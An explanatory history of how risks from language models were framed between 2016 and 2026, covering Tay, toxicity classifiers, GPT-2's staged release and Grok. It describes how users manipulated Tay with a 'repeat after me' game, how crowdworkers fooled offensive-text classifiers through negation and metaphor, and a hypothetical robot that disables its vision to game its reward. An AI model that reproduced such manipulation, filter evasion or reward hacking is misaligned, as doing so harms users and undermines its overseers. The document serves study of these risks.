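# Which risks of language models were named, from the 2010s to 2026: hate speech, bombs and drugs, then persuasion, fraud, mental health and jobs

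## What "AI safety" and "misuse" meant in the 2010s

A language model is a computer program that estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the opening of a sentence. It can write a paragraph by repeatedly adding a likely word and predicting again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, work this way. Between 2016 and 2026, the harms that developers, researchers and governments expected from such programs changed a great deal. Hate speech was an early concern. People had also been writing about fraud, persuasion and unemployment for years by the time questions about bombs and drugs became standard tests, around 2021 to 2023. A common account of this history wrongly puts bombs and drugs at the start, alongside hate speech, and adds fraud, propaganda and lost jobs only after ChatGPT.

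In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, Shevlane compares training a language model to a game of guessing the missing word. The developer feeds in text from the internet, the program predicts the next word, and the training software adjusts the program's millions of internal numbers, called parameters, after each guess. Nobody has to label the text by hand, so the collections can be very large. They also contain whatever people have put on the internet, including insults and chemistry, which is why a single program can raise such different worries.

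### Accidents and superintelligence

For most of the 2010s, researchers who used the phrase "AI safety" meant accidents, not slurs or bomb recipes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (June 2016) set out five research problems that became the field's standard agenda. Dario Amodei, then at Google and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote it with Chris Olah and other researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of a real-world AI system.

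The 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used an imaginary office-cleaning robot as its running example. The robot might knock over a vase because its designers rewarded speed and did not account for vases (a side effect). If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision (reward hacking). It ought to check with people before throwing away something they may want, but it cannot ask every time (scalable oversight). While trying out new ways to mop, it must not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration). Habits it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor, a mismatch between training and use called distributional shift.

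"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) hardly discusses language. It describes systems that only give people recommendations as having relatively limited potential for harm, compared with machines that control industrial processes. Its section on distributional shift does mention that a language model could produce offensive text while classifying it with high confidence as unproblematic. Near the end, the paper lists neighbouring subjects in a line or so each: privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy (including economic effects). Discrimination, misuse and unemployment were therefore all named in 2016, but as urgent subjects left to others.

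"AI safety" also had a more speculative sense. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that AI systems far more capable than people might threaten humanity's existence. Shevlane summarizes the difficulty as designing such a system so that it reliably acts in human interests; if the design fails, catastrophe follows. As with the robot, nobody would have intended the harm. Amodei and colleagues placed Bostrom in a "futurist community" and thought talk of extreme scenarios could become needlessly speculative.

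*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a practical guide, still describes AI safety as the study of long-term risks from artificial general intelligence, and lists the five problems of 2016 as the field's subject matter. A 2022 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues uses the term more broadly, to include the monitoring of systems and their effects on society. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) contrasts that survey with the older agenda.

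### Bias and offensive text

Researchers who worried about prejudice in AI systems mostly described their work as fairness, bias or ethics rather than safety. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the formal beginnings of both AI safety and AI ethics to the mid-2010s. AI ethics had its own conferences, including AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society) and FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency). According to Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), when a system fails, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers look for a social system that encodes old inequities and spreads them.

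Roytburg and Miller measured the separation between safety and ethics research in 6,442 papers published at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. By their keywords, 2,874 papers dealt only with safety, 2,959 only with ethics, and 609 with both. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-author links stayed within one category. This is a strong separation, but about half of those authors (2,328 of 4,564) had used keywords from both lists, so it was weaker than the 83.1% suggests. The data also start in 2020, after the split had formed, so they cannot show how it arose.

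Some researchers working on dialogue programs had also begun to use "safety" in a sense nearer to today's, to mean that a program behaved acceptably towards the person talking to it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay had posted racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016, and by 2019 two groups had published datasets meant to make dialogue programs "safe" in this sense.

### Malicious use

Researchers in both traditions wrote little about people who want to do harm. On 11 August 2016 the AI researcher Ian Goodfellow answered a question on Quora about when AI safety would become a serious issue, and wrote that he thought the most important issue was malicious use by human beings. He called it dangerously limited to worry only that a machine's goals might differ from "ours", because people have different goals and different people build and control AI. He pointed out that people already used simple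 AI to break CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell humans from programs, and he thought targeted assassination differed from this only in degree. Shevlane found no earlier use of the phrase "malicious use of AI", but Amodei and colleagues had raised the idea two months before, in a single line on "abuse" with a footnote about a criminal who trains a "smart hacker" system to break into a website.

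In February 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, gave misuse a full treatment. It reported and extended the findings of a workshop held in Oxford a year earlier, titled "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". The 26 authors, including Amodei, came from universities, think tanks, a security company and OpenAI. They defined malicious use as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. They wrote that AI safety dealt with unintended harm, and that algorithmic bias had so far received more attention than deliberate attacks. They left out indirect threats such as mass unemployment, though they called them real, important and urgent. They considered only technology that existed or might plausibly exist within five years, that is, by early 2023.

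Brundage and colleagues' main argument is economic. Many attacks are rare because they take skilled labour. Once a program can do that work, repeating it costs little, so more people can afford to attack, attack more often, and target victims who were not worth the trouble before. They applied this argument to three domains and wrote short stories to illustrate them.

- Digital security covers attacks on computers and the people who use them. In one story the administrator of a security robot clicks on an advertisement for model trains, which a program has chosen from her online profile. She opens the infected brochure and so gives away her password.
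- Physical security covers attacks on people and infrastructure. A cleaning robot with a bomb inside joins a ministry's own robots, sweeps the corridors with them, recognises the finance minister and drives at her.
- Political security covers surveillance, propaganda and deception. Police detain a man whom a prediction system has flagged after he posted angry rants and ordered materials for a protest. Other scenarios include forged videos of state leaders and personalised disinformation for voters in swing districts.

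In the paper's scenarios, a robot or a drone carries the explosives, and the paper cites earlier Islamic State attacks with drones that humans piloted. Chemicals come up mainly in an appendix on older technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses, as part of a question about what AI policy might learn from the control of chemical, biological and nuclear materials. Illegal drugs appear in a passing comparison between how a state might restrict sales of dangerous drones and how it restricts the ingredients of drugs. The scenario closest to the later worry about expert knowledge is one in which AI lets low-skill individuals carry out attacks that once took high skill, such as with a self-aiming sniper rifle. No one in these scenarios asks a chatbot how to make anything. Chatbots appear instead as lures that win a victim's trust through long conversation.

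The report discusses fraud much more fully. A spear phishing message is a fraudulent message written for one person, often in the name of a friend or colleague. It is more effective than mass spam but takes more work, since somebody has to research the victim first. Brundage and colleagues expected automation to weaken that trade-off. They cited an experiment in which researchers at the security firm ZeroFox built a program that wrote tweets tailored to a user's known interests, and many recipients clicked on the link in them. The report also covers imitation of a person's voice, and programs that pick victims by their estimated wealth and willingness to pay.

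The authors were more pessimistic about persuasion. Public social media profiles could already be used to predict personality reasonably well, so a sophisticated system might work out what to say to each person, and when, to win a vote or recruit a terrorist. They thought people would be much harder to protect from manipulation than computers from attack. They admitted that their evidence was thin. They knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI, and they found it unclear how far automated accounts had shaped public opinion.

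"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) urged AI developers to adopt red teaming, a practice from the military and computer security in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. At the time, this mostly meant hacking exercises and inputs that fool image classifiers. With chatbots, it came to mean trying to get them to produce harmful text.

### Named, tested, acted on

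Naming a risk, testing for it and acting on it are separate stages. In this report, people have named a risk once it appears in a published list, they test for it once they routinely measure systems for it, and they act on it once a release decision, a product change or a law depends on it. The order can vary. Brundage and colleagues named machine-written fake news as a risk in February 2018. A year later, before any routine test for it existed, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, partly because of that risk, although by Shevlane's account its staff had formed their view largely by playing with the model.

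In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for evaluating or improving the safety of language models, most of them collections of questions or sentence openings that a tester runs through a model. Only 9 date from 2020 or earlier. Researchers published 16 in 2021, 17 in 2022, 43 in 2023 and 59 in 2024. Of the 25 from 2018 to 2021, 14 measure bias, and 13 of those measure gender bias. The earliest, from mid-2018, check whether programs rely on stereotypes about men and women when working out whom a pronoun refers to. Datasets that cover many harms at once became prominent only in 2022, when datasets on one specific danger first appeared.

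Röttger and colleagues counted only datasets that anyone can download, so they left out companies' private tests, and they expected to have missed some public ones. Their 25 early datasets also include those from 2021, so the count extends past the 2010s. But they probably did not miss many public tests on weapons or drugs from 2018 or 2019.

The common picture is half right about the 2010s. Hateful and offensive text was a concern, in public after Tay and in research on dialogue programs by 2019, though researchers mostly measured gender stereotypes. Instructions for bombs and drugs were not a recognized concern of the decade. Their absence from the 2018 report suggests this but does not prove it, since the report presents its scenarios as illustrations and states that the list is not exhaustive. Somebody may well have thought of the problem earlier, but it was not on the lists that people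 worked from.

### Accident, misuse and structure

By early 2019, people usually sorted the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse. An accident happens when a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Misuse happens when a user deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, for example by forging a video to disrupt an election. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an essay on the website Lawfare, that these categories left out a great deal, including structural harms. In a structural harm, the technology works as designed and nobody abuses it, but it does damage by changing the conditions under which people compete and make decisions.

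Their example was the European railway network of 1914. Its interlocking timetables forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, this helped to bring on the First World War. The structural effects of AI they mentioned included monopolies, the erosion of privacy and the displacement of labour. They also offered a rough test, which was to ask whether the risk would fall much if a single person had behaved differently. If not, the cause is structural, and the remedy has to bind many parties at once.

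When this scheme is applied to language models, a chatbot's insult to someone who asked about the weather counts as an accident. A user who has a chatbot write fifty abusive messages to send to a colleague is misusing it. If translators lose work because employers can buy a program that translates well, the harm is structural.

The categories overlap more than the examples suggest. Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves discussed a fatal crash that looks like an accident, though competition did much to cause it. An Uber test car killed a person in early 2018. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors, at a time when their chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting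 the unit.

Negligence is similarly hard to classify as accident or misuse. One commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a later post on the forum LessWrong about risks to human existence, placed negligent but unintended harm between the two. Rohin Shah replied that when a company releases a product, calling the harm an "accident" does not excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. A developer that releases a chatbot after hardly testing it is in much the same position, because it intended no harm but could have prevented some.

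## Microsoft's Tay and the measurement of hateful text

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it 16 hours later. By then Tay had posted more than 96,000 messages, some of them racist, sexist or antisemitic. Microsoft had acted on the risk of hateful text about four years before researchers had a common test for it.

### How users steered Tay

Microsoft designed Tay to talk like a 19-year-old American woman. Fortune (2016) reported that, in explaining how Tay worked, the company mentioned only "relevant public data", AI, and material from a staff that included improvisational comedians. Kati London, a Microsoft researcher, told a reporter before the launch that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it. Microsoft had released similar chatbots in China and Japan without seeing anything like Tay's hateful posts.

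BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes the main trick, a game called "repeat after me". When one user tried to draw an antisemitic remark out of Tay in ordinary conversation, Tay declined to comment. The user then started the game, and Tay repeated the remark. Tay could also circle a face in a photograph and caption it, so people sent in pictures of Hitler. Word spread on the message boards 4chan and 8chan, and their users joined in.

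Not all of Tay's hateful replies were copied. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered "It was made up" and added a clapping emoji. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) argues that headlines about a neo-Nazi chatbot credited Tay with an ideology it did not have. Tay could identify "the Holocaust" as a noun and produce words associated with it, but knew nothing about the event.

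Sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News about Tay's vulgarity filters, and the developers had prepared answers on a few sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold. But a vulgarity filter will not block "It was made up", because the sentence contains no vulgar word.

Microsoft at first blamed Tay's users. A spokesperson told the trade publication eWeek (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*) that some of them had made a "coordinated effort" to abuse Tay's commenting skills. On 25 March, Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and took full responsibility for failing to foresee the attack, which it said had exploited a vulnerability. The BBC's Dave Lee pointed out in *Tay* (2016) that the company did not explain what the vulnerability was. Five days after the apology, Microsoft accidentally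 put Tay back online during testing. Tay tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, got stuck in a loop telling people to take a rest, and went offline again. The cannabis tweet was the closest the affair came to the later worry about drugs, but it gave no instructions for making them.

The affair involved both deliberate misuse by some users and an accident by Microsoft. New America agrees with the designer Caroline Sinders that a chatbot has a design flaw if people can teach it to be racist. Besides damaging Microsoft's reputation, Tay sent messages harassing the game designer Zoe Quinn, who said that any engineer in 2016 ought to ask how a product could be used to hurt someone.

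### Pressure on the platforms

When Tay appeared, governments were already pressing social networks to remove hateful posts written by people. On 24 March, the day Tay went offline, EU justice and interior ministers met to discuss the terrorist attacks in Brussels two days earlier. Their joint statement called for a code of conduct against online hate speech by June. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to one in May.

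The European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online* followed existing EU law in defining illegal hate speech as public incitement to violence or hatred against people because of their race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. The companies promised to review most valid complaints within 24 hours and to remove illegal posts where necessary. The code does not mention text written by machines. Two digital-rights groups, EDRi and Access Now, complained that the negotiators had excluded civil society and that the code put companies' terms of service ahead of the law, as Fortune (2016) reported. Germany went further in 2017 and required platforms by law to remove clearly illegal content.

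Rules like these created demand for software that could sort posts faster than people. Researchers later used that software to test language models.

### The toxicity score

The New York Times had a team read every comment before publication, about 11,000 a day, so it could open only around a tenth of its articles to comments, according to Google's *When computers learn to swear*. That February 2017 post launched Perspective, a free tool from Jigsaw, a technology incubator within Google's parent company, Alphabet. A publisher's software sends Perspective a comment and receives a toxicity score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely readers are to consider the comment toxic. The publisher can then pass high-scoring comments to a moderator or show commenters the score before they post.

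The scores predict how people would rate a new comment. Reviewers rated hundreds of thousands of comments on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy", as TechNewsWorld reported, and a program learned from those ratings. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion, according to Nieman Lab (2017). The Guardian, The Economist and Wikipedia were also among the first to test the tool.

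This definition differs from that of hate speech. "You idiot, the match is on Sunday" is rude but attacks no group, while a polite paragraph can argue that a minority should lose its rights. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the tool and found that researchers often treated its toxicity score as a measure of hate speech, political incivility or the safety of a language model.

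The score is also easy to misread. A comment scored 0.9 is more likely to be toxic than one scored 0.6, but not necessarily more abusive. Jigsaw calibrated the scores on a collection in which half the comments were toxic, a far larger share than on most websites. Suppose that nine in ten comments scored 0.9 in that collection are toxic. On a site where only 2% of comments are toxic, a comment with the same score would have about a 16% chance of being toxic, because harmless comments far outnumber toxic ones there.

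### Offensive messages without swearwords

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan, Humeau and colleagues at Facebook cited the attacks on Tay as a reason to expect that people would deliberately look for weaknesses in any system. They started with a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Then they paid crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to write messages that the classifier marked as safe but that the workers themselves considered offensive. They defined "offensive" as not acceptable in a friendly conversation with someone you have just met online. After collecting 1,000 such messages, they retrained the classifier on them and asked the workers to fool the new version, for three rounds in all.

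The workers swore much less when they had to get offensive messages past a classifier. Profanity appeared in 2.6%, 1.5% and 1.2% of the messages in the three adversarial rounds, compared with 18.2% when other workers wrote offensive messages with no classifier to beat. In the adversarial rounds, the workers turned to negation, figures of speech such as "snakes hiding in the grass", and remarks that readers need some knowledge of the world to recognize as offensive.

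Dinan and colleagues measured their classifiers with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a classifier misses offensive messages or flags harmless ones. On the adversarial messages from all three rounds, a classifier retrained on ordinary offensive messages scored 41.8, while one retrained on adversarial messages scored 67.6. The second classifier did somewhat worse than the original on the Wikipedia comments (78.0 against 83.3), and workers could still write offensive messages that it missed. Developers later had crowdworkers attack chatbots directly in the same way.

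### RealToxicityPrompts

All this work judged text that people had written. In September 2020, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used the toxicity score to judge text written by language models in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, scored them with Perspective, and picked 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, 100,000 in all. They cut each sentence in half and gave a model the first half as a prompt. For each prompt, the model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Perspective scored each one. A score of 0.5 or more counted as toxic.

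The main result is the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations is toxic. The table gives this chance for three generations of OpenAI's GPT series and two versions of Salesforce's CTRL model.

| Model | After a non-toxic prompt | After a toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-3 | 50% | 87% |
| CTRL, web style | 50% | 85% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia style | 44% | 82% |

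These figures measure how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, so they do not mean that half of what GPT-3 wrote was toxic. If each continuation has a 3% chance of being toxic, the chance that all 25 are clean is 0.97^25, or about 47%, which leaves a 53% chance of at least one toxic continuation. With a 1% chance per continuation, it is still 22%. The result also depends on how the risk is spread across prompts. If half the prompts have a 6% chance per continuation and the rest have none, the average is again 3%, but the measure falls to 39%. The measure is useful to a developer who wants to know whether a model will sooner or later embarrass a company with many users, but it is a poor guide to what one user will typically see.

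Gehman and colleagues also tried to make GPT-2 less toxic. Blocking a list of slurs and swearwords lowered the 48% only to 43%, while further training on non-toxic web pages lowered it to 23%. PPLM, a method that uses a toxicity classifier to steer the model as it writes, reached 17% but took 14 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2. The researchers drew only 10 continuations per prompt with PPLM, which probably makes its result look better because fewer continuations mean fewer chances of a toxic one.

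The models could learn toxic language from their training data. Perspective classified 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training data as toxic, although OpenAI had excluded some offensive Reddit communities. Users had shared at least 40,000 of the documents on The_Donald, a forum that Reddit had restricted.

The test soon became routine. Google's paper *GLaM* (2021), which introduced a large language model, used the same prompts and classifier, and warned that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be a serious problem for a product. Hartmann and colleagues found 61 papers that used Perspective to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to remove toxic text from training data.

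### Dialect and the names of minorities

RealToxicityPrompts relied on a classifier that its authors already knew was open to a serious objection. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for training such classifiers. It estimated from each tweet's vocabulary how likely the tweet was to be in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans use. In one collection of about 25,000 tweets, that estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive", on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Classifiers trained on these labels reproduced the pattern and were up to twice as likely to call tweets in the dialect offensive. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found evidence of racial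 bias in classifiers trained on five sets of Twitter data.

The correlation alone could mean that tweets in African American English really were ruder. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that drew annotators' attention to a tweet's dialect or its author's likely race. Annotators then labelled significantly fewer of the tweets in African American English as offensive, so at least part of the gap came from readers misjudging an unfamiliar way of speaking. The word-based estimate is a rough stand-in for race, since many African Americans do not write in the dialect and some people who do are not African American.

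Naming a minority could also raise a sentence's toxicity score. In Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. The classifier seems to have relied on identity words that are common in abuse, regardless of how the sentence used them. It also missed much real abuse, especially when the hostility was implied or the text was not in English. One Hindi insult scored 0.10, while its English equivalent scored 0.97.

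These errors matter more when a developer uses the classifier to filter training data. Gehman and colleagues warned that such filtering could remove text by African American writers and leave a model worse at handling their language. Hartmann and colleagues add that if the developer then tests the model with the same classifier, they will not notice the loss, because the classifier makes the same mistakes in the test as it did in the filtering.

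Jigsaw published its failures, which few companies did, and held a public competition to reduce this kind of bias. It also retrained Perspective from time to time without version numbers, so a model could look safer than an older one only because its developer had tested it later. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version of Perspective, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%. The order of 37 language models in a well-known comparison also changed.

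Developers have since moved to classifiers that cover more than rudeness. OpenAI's moderation tool sorts text into thirteen fixed categories. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma take a written policy as input along with the text, so a developer can define what counts as a violation. This deals with the vagueness of "toxic" but leaves the definition to whoever writes the policy. Hartmann and colleagues point out that developers rarely track versions of these policies either. Jigsaw will close Perspective on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives lower demand for a standalone tool as one reason. Hartmann and colleagues, who criticize Perspective, concede that its faults are so well known partly because Jigsaw disclosed so much, and that nobody can inspect its closed competitors as closely.

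### Grok

Nine years after Tay, another chatbot praised Hitler on the same social network, by then called X. On 8 July 2025 Grok, developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames. xAI deleted posts and apologised on 12 July. It blamed a change in the instructions its software gave the model, which it said had been active for 16 hours, the same length of time as Tay's first appearance. The instructions had told Grok not to fear offending people who were "politically correct" and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which it did even when the post was extremist.

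Toxicity tests had been routine for years by then, but a test like RealToxicityPrompts examines a model by itself, so it would not show what the model does after someone edits its instructions on a live service. xAI was also more specific about the cause than Microsoft had been in 2016.

In January 2025 the European Commission brought a revised version of the 2016 code under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to its page *The EU Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online*. After the July posts, Poland's government said it would report Grok to the Commission, and a Turkish court ordered some of Grok's content blocked. In November 2025 Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been designed for disinfection. Holocaust denial is a crime in France, and Paris prosecutors added the posts to an existing investigation of X.

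## GPT-2 and GPT-3: fake news was feared, spam was found

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but declined to release it. AI researchers normally published their models with their papers so that others could check the results and build on them. OpenAI published a paper, code for generating text and a much smaller model with 124 million parameters. It withheld three larger models, the training code and the eight million web pages used for training.

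OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed four malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing. The list did not include weapons or drugs. Most of the four uses had already appeared in the 2018 report on malicious use. That report's lead author, Miles Brundage, now worked at OpenAI and helped write the announcement.

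GPT-2 wrote unusually well, but not reliably. In the best-known sample, OpenAI gave it two sentences about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and it continued them as a news story with an invented Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. It sometimes described impossible things, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI estimated that the model produced reasonable text about half the time on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, and did worse on technical ones.

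### The elections of 2016 and 2018

Shevlane interviewed several people at OpenAI about the decision. A senior member of staff, whom he calls Cameron, said that colleagues had played with GPT-2 throughout 2018 and wondered whether they had made "deep fakes for text", a reference to forged videos. Some told Cameron not to release it before the midterms, the US congressional elections of November 2018. Another interviewee mentioned the misinformation on Facebook during the 2016 and 2018 elections, which seemed more worrying now that a program could fluently write completely untrue stories. Around the turn of the year, Cameron generated fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and posted samples for colleagues, who became much more alarmed.

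The midterms mattered mainly because they led OpenAI's staff to picture misuse of GPT-2 as false political stories in large numbers. The elections themselves cannot explain why OpenAI held the model back in February, since they had been over for three months when OpenAI announced it.

Cameron gave two further reasons. The first was symbolic. OpenAI wanted AI researchers to get used to withholding work before they built something more dangerous. The second was competition. In January 2019 Google researchers had described a related system and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting applications. Cameron and others concluded that Google would soon start the public discussion if OpenAI did not. These are recollections from interviews held between 2019 and 2021, and people may describe their motives as better than they were. But the symbolic motive is more believable because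 it is not especially flattering to admit.

### Alarmism or publicity

Many AI researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating. One joked on Twitter that GPT-2 had beaten the previous record on a standard word-prediction test by 0.8 points, adding, "So it's dangerous now." Others were annoyed that journalists had seen the model before scientists, and one accused OpenAI of using the media to hype it. OpenAI was raising money in 2019 and moving away from its non-profit status, so a publicity stunt seemed plausible. Shevlane points out that this suspicion is hard for any laboratory to escape, because a laboratory that warns it has built something new and dangerous is also claiming credit for building something new.

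The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had a narrower complaint: whether or not OpenAI was right to withhold the model, its release strategy "could have been much better", and hinting at dangers without backing them up carried risks of its own. The online magazine The Gradient published both sides. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* argued for publication, while *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* answered that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. A post on the website fast.ai, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), made a case for release because that side had received little careful thought, but did not claim to settle the matter.

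*OpenAI's GPT-2* (KDnuggets, 2019), by a former OpenAI intern, addressed the accusation of hype. In late 2016 the writer had searched the output of an earlier dialogue program for a single sentence that made sense in context, so GPT-2's unicorn story came as a shock. That reaction supports OpenAI's view that the text was a real advance, but it doesn't show that anyone would misuse it.

OpenAI had answered some of these objections in advance. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, but argued that a delay would at least give people time to discuss what to do. It also compared AI with biotechnology and computer security, where researchers have long debated what to publish. None of this addressed EFF's complaint, which was about evidence. OpenAI collected some evidence over the next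 nine months.

### Tests of fake news and extremist text

In May 2019 OpenAI named its approach "staged release". It would publish larger versions one at a time and watch what people did with each before deciding on the next. MIT Technology Review noted that the first version had been only 8% of the full size. OpenAI also gave four outside groups early access to the larger models. Teams at the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin studied bias and the detection of machine-written text. The other two studied fake news and extremism, and their results appeared in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019).

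Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether people believed GPT-2's news stories. In an early round, a person picked some of the better samples. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers judged these credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. But a propagandist who had to pay someone to pick the stories would lose much of the saving that made the threat worrying, so Kreps and McCain ran a second study without human selection.

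For the second study, OpenAI had three sizes of GPT-2 write 300 stories each, all starting from the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program then removed stray advertisements and similar clutter. For each model, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added up the three ratings and rescaled the total to a range of 1 to 10.

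| Released | Parameters | Average credibility (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | not tested |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

A score of 6.91 corresponds to an average rating of almost 3 out of 4 on each question. The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, although 19 of the 200 readers gave the largest model full marks, compared with 14 for the next largest. Many readers noticed errors but explained them away because the overall story seemed plausible. One objected that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Several suspected that the story they read was fake news, but nobody suggested that a machine had written it.

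The study used a single news event and compared the models with one another, not with real journalism. Readers can also find a story credible without changing their minds, and researchers measured persuasion properly only later. OpenAI nevertheless took the result as a reason to publish the largest model, since it seemed to add little to the one already available. That reasoning depends on the size of the steps between releases. If OpenAI had gone straight from 355 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the same figures would have shown a significant increase in credibility.

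At the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie asked whether extremists could turn GPT-2 into a propaganda writer. They assembled four collections of texts:

- manifestos by white supremacist attackers, including Anders Breivik and Dylann Roof
- translated speeches by Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State
- anarchist writing, including 22 issues of the magazine *Green Anarchy*
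- Marxist-Leninist works, including books by Lenin and Mao.

They then fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on each collection, training it further on those texts so that it would imitate them. Each copy produced about 50 passages, beginning with the words "The greatest danger facing the world today is". The researchers fed the last sentence of each output back in as the next prompt, three times, to see whether the model would stay on its subject.

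The fine-tuned models' output mostly matched the ideology of their sources. It used the same vocabulary, and software that groups texts by topic separated the passages fairly cleanly by ideology. There were lapses, such as a passage from the white supremacist model that attacked Christianity for several lines before returning to the subject of Islam, apparently because Breivik sets out arguments against Christianity in his manifesto in order to rebut them.

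OpenAI summarized this as a finding that extremist groups can use GPT-2 for misuse. The experiment only partly supports that, because it showed that a small team could produce passages in the right style but did not test whether the passages would win over recruits. The Middlebury researchers thought quality might matter less than volume. Extremists often try to swamp the discussion under a YouTube video or a Reddit post, and comments written for that purpose only have to roughly fit what they reply to.

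Detecting such text was difficult. An existing detector recognized few of the fine-tuned passages. But it almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, so an expert might still suspect an account if the detector flagged one or two percent of its posts. OpenAI's detector identified text from the largest GPT-2 model without fine-tuning about 95% of the time, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate in real use.

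### The end of the staged release

OpenAI's staff also watched websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organized hate campaigns. According to Solaiman and colleagues, some users talked about using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but they showed little technical understanding, and the staff saw nobody writing code to do it. The staff attributed the talk to press coverage of the launch, and it had declined by mid-May. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

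That finding could miss government agencies and skilled criminal groups, which, as OpenAI acknowledged, do not discuss their plans on open forums. It also provides little evidence about the version that had worried OpenAI most, because OpenAI released only the two smallest versions in the first six months.

Other people were meanwhile building their own copies. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the largest model with roughly $43,000 worth of free computing from Google, and that he intended to publish it. Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team, told him about Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy accepted the point but still leaned towards publishing. He was persuaded by a later argument that had almost nothing to do with fake news. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of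 superintelligent AI, told him that a program that produced rambling text would do little direct harm, but that developers needed to learn caution before they built far more powerful systems. Leahy immediately decided to keep his copy private, though it turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2.

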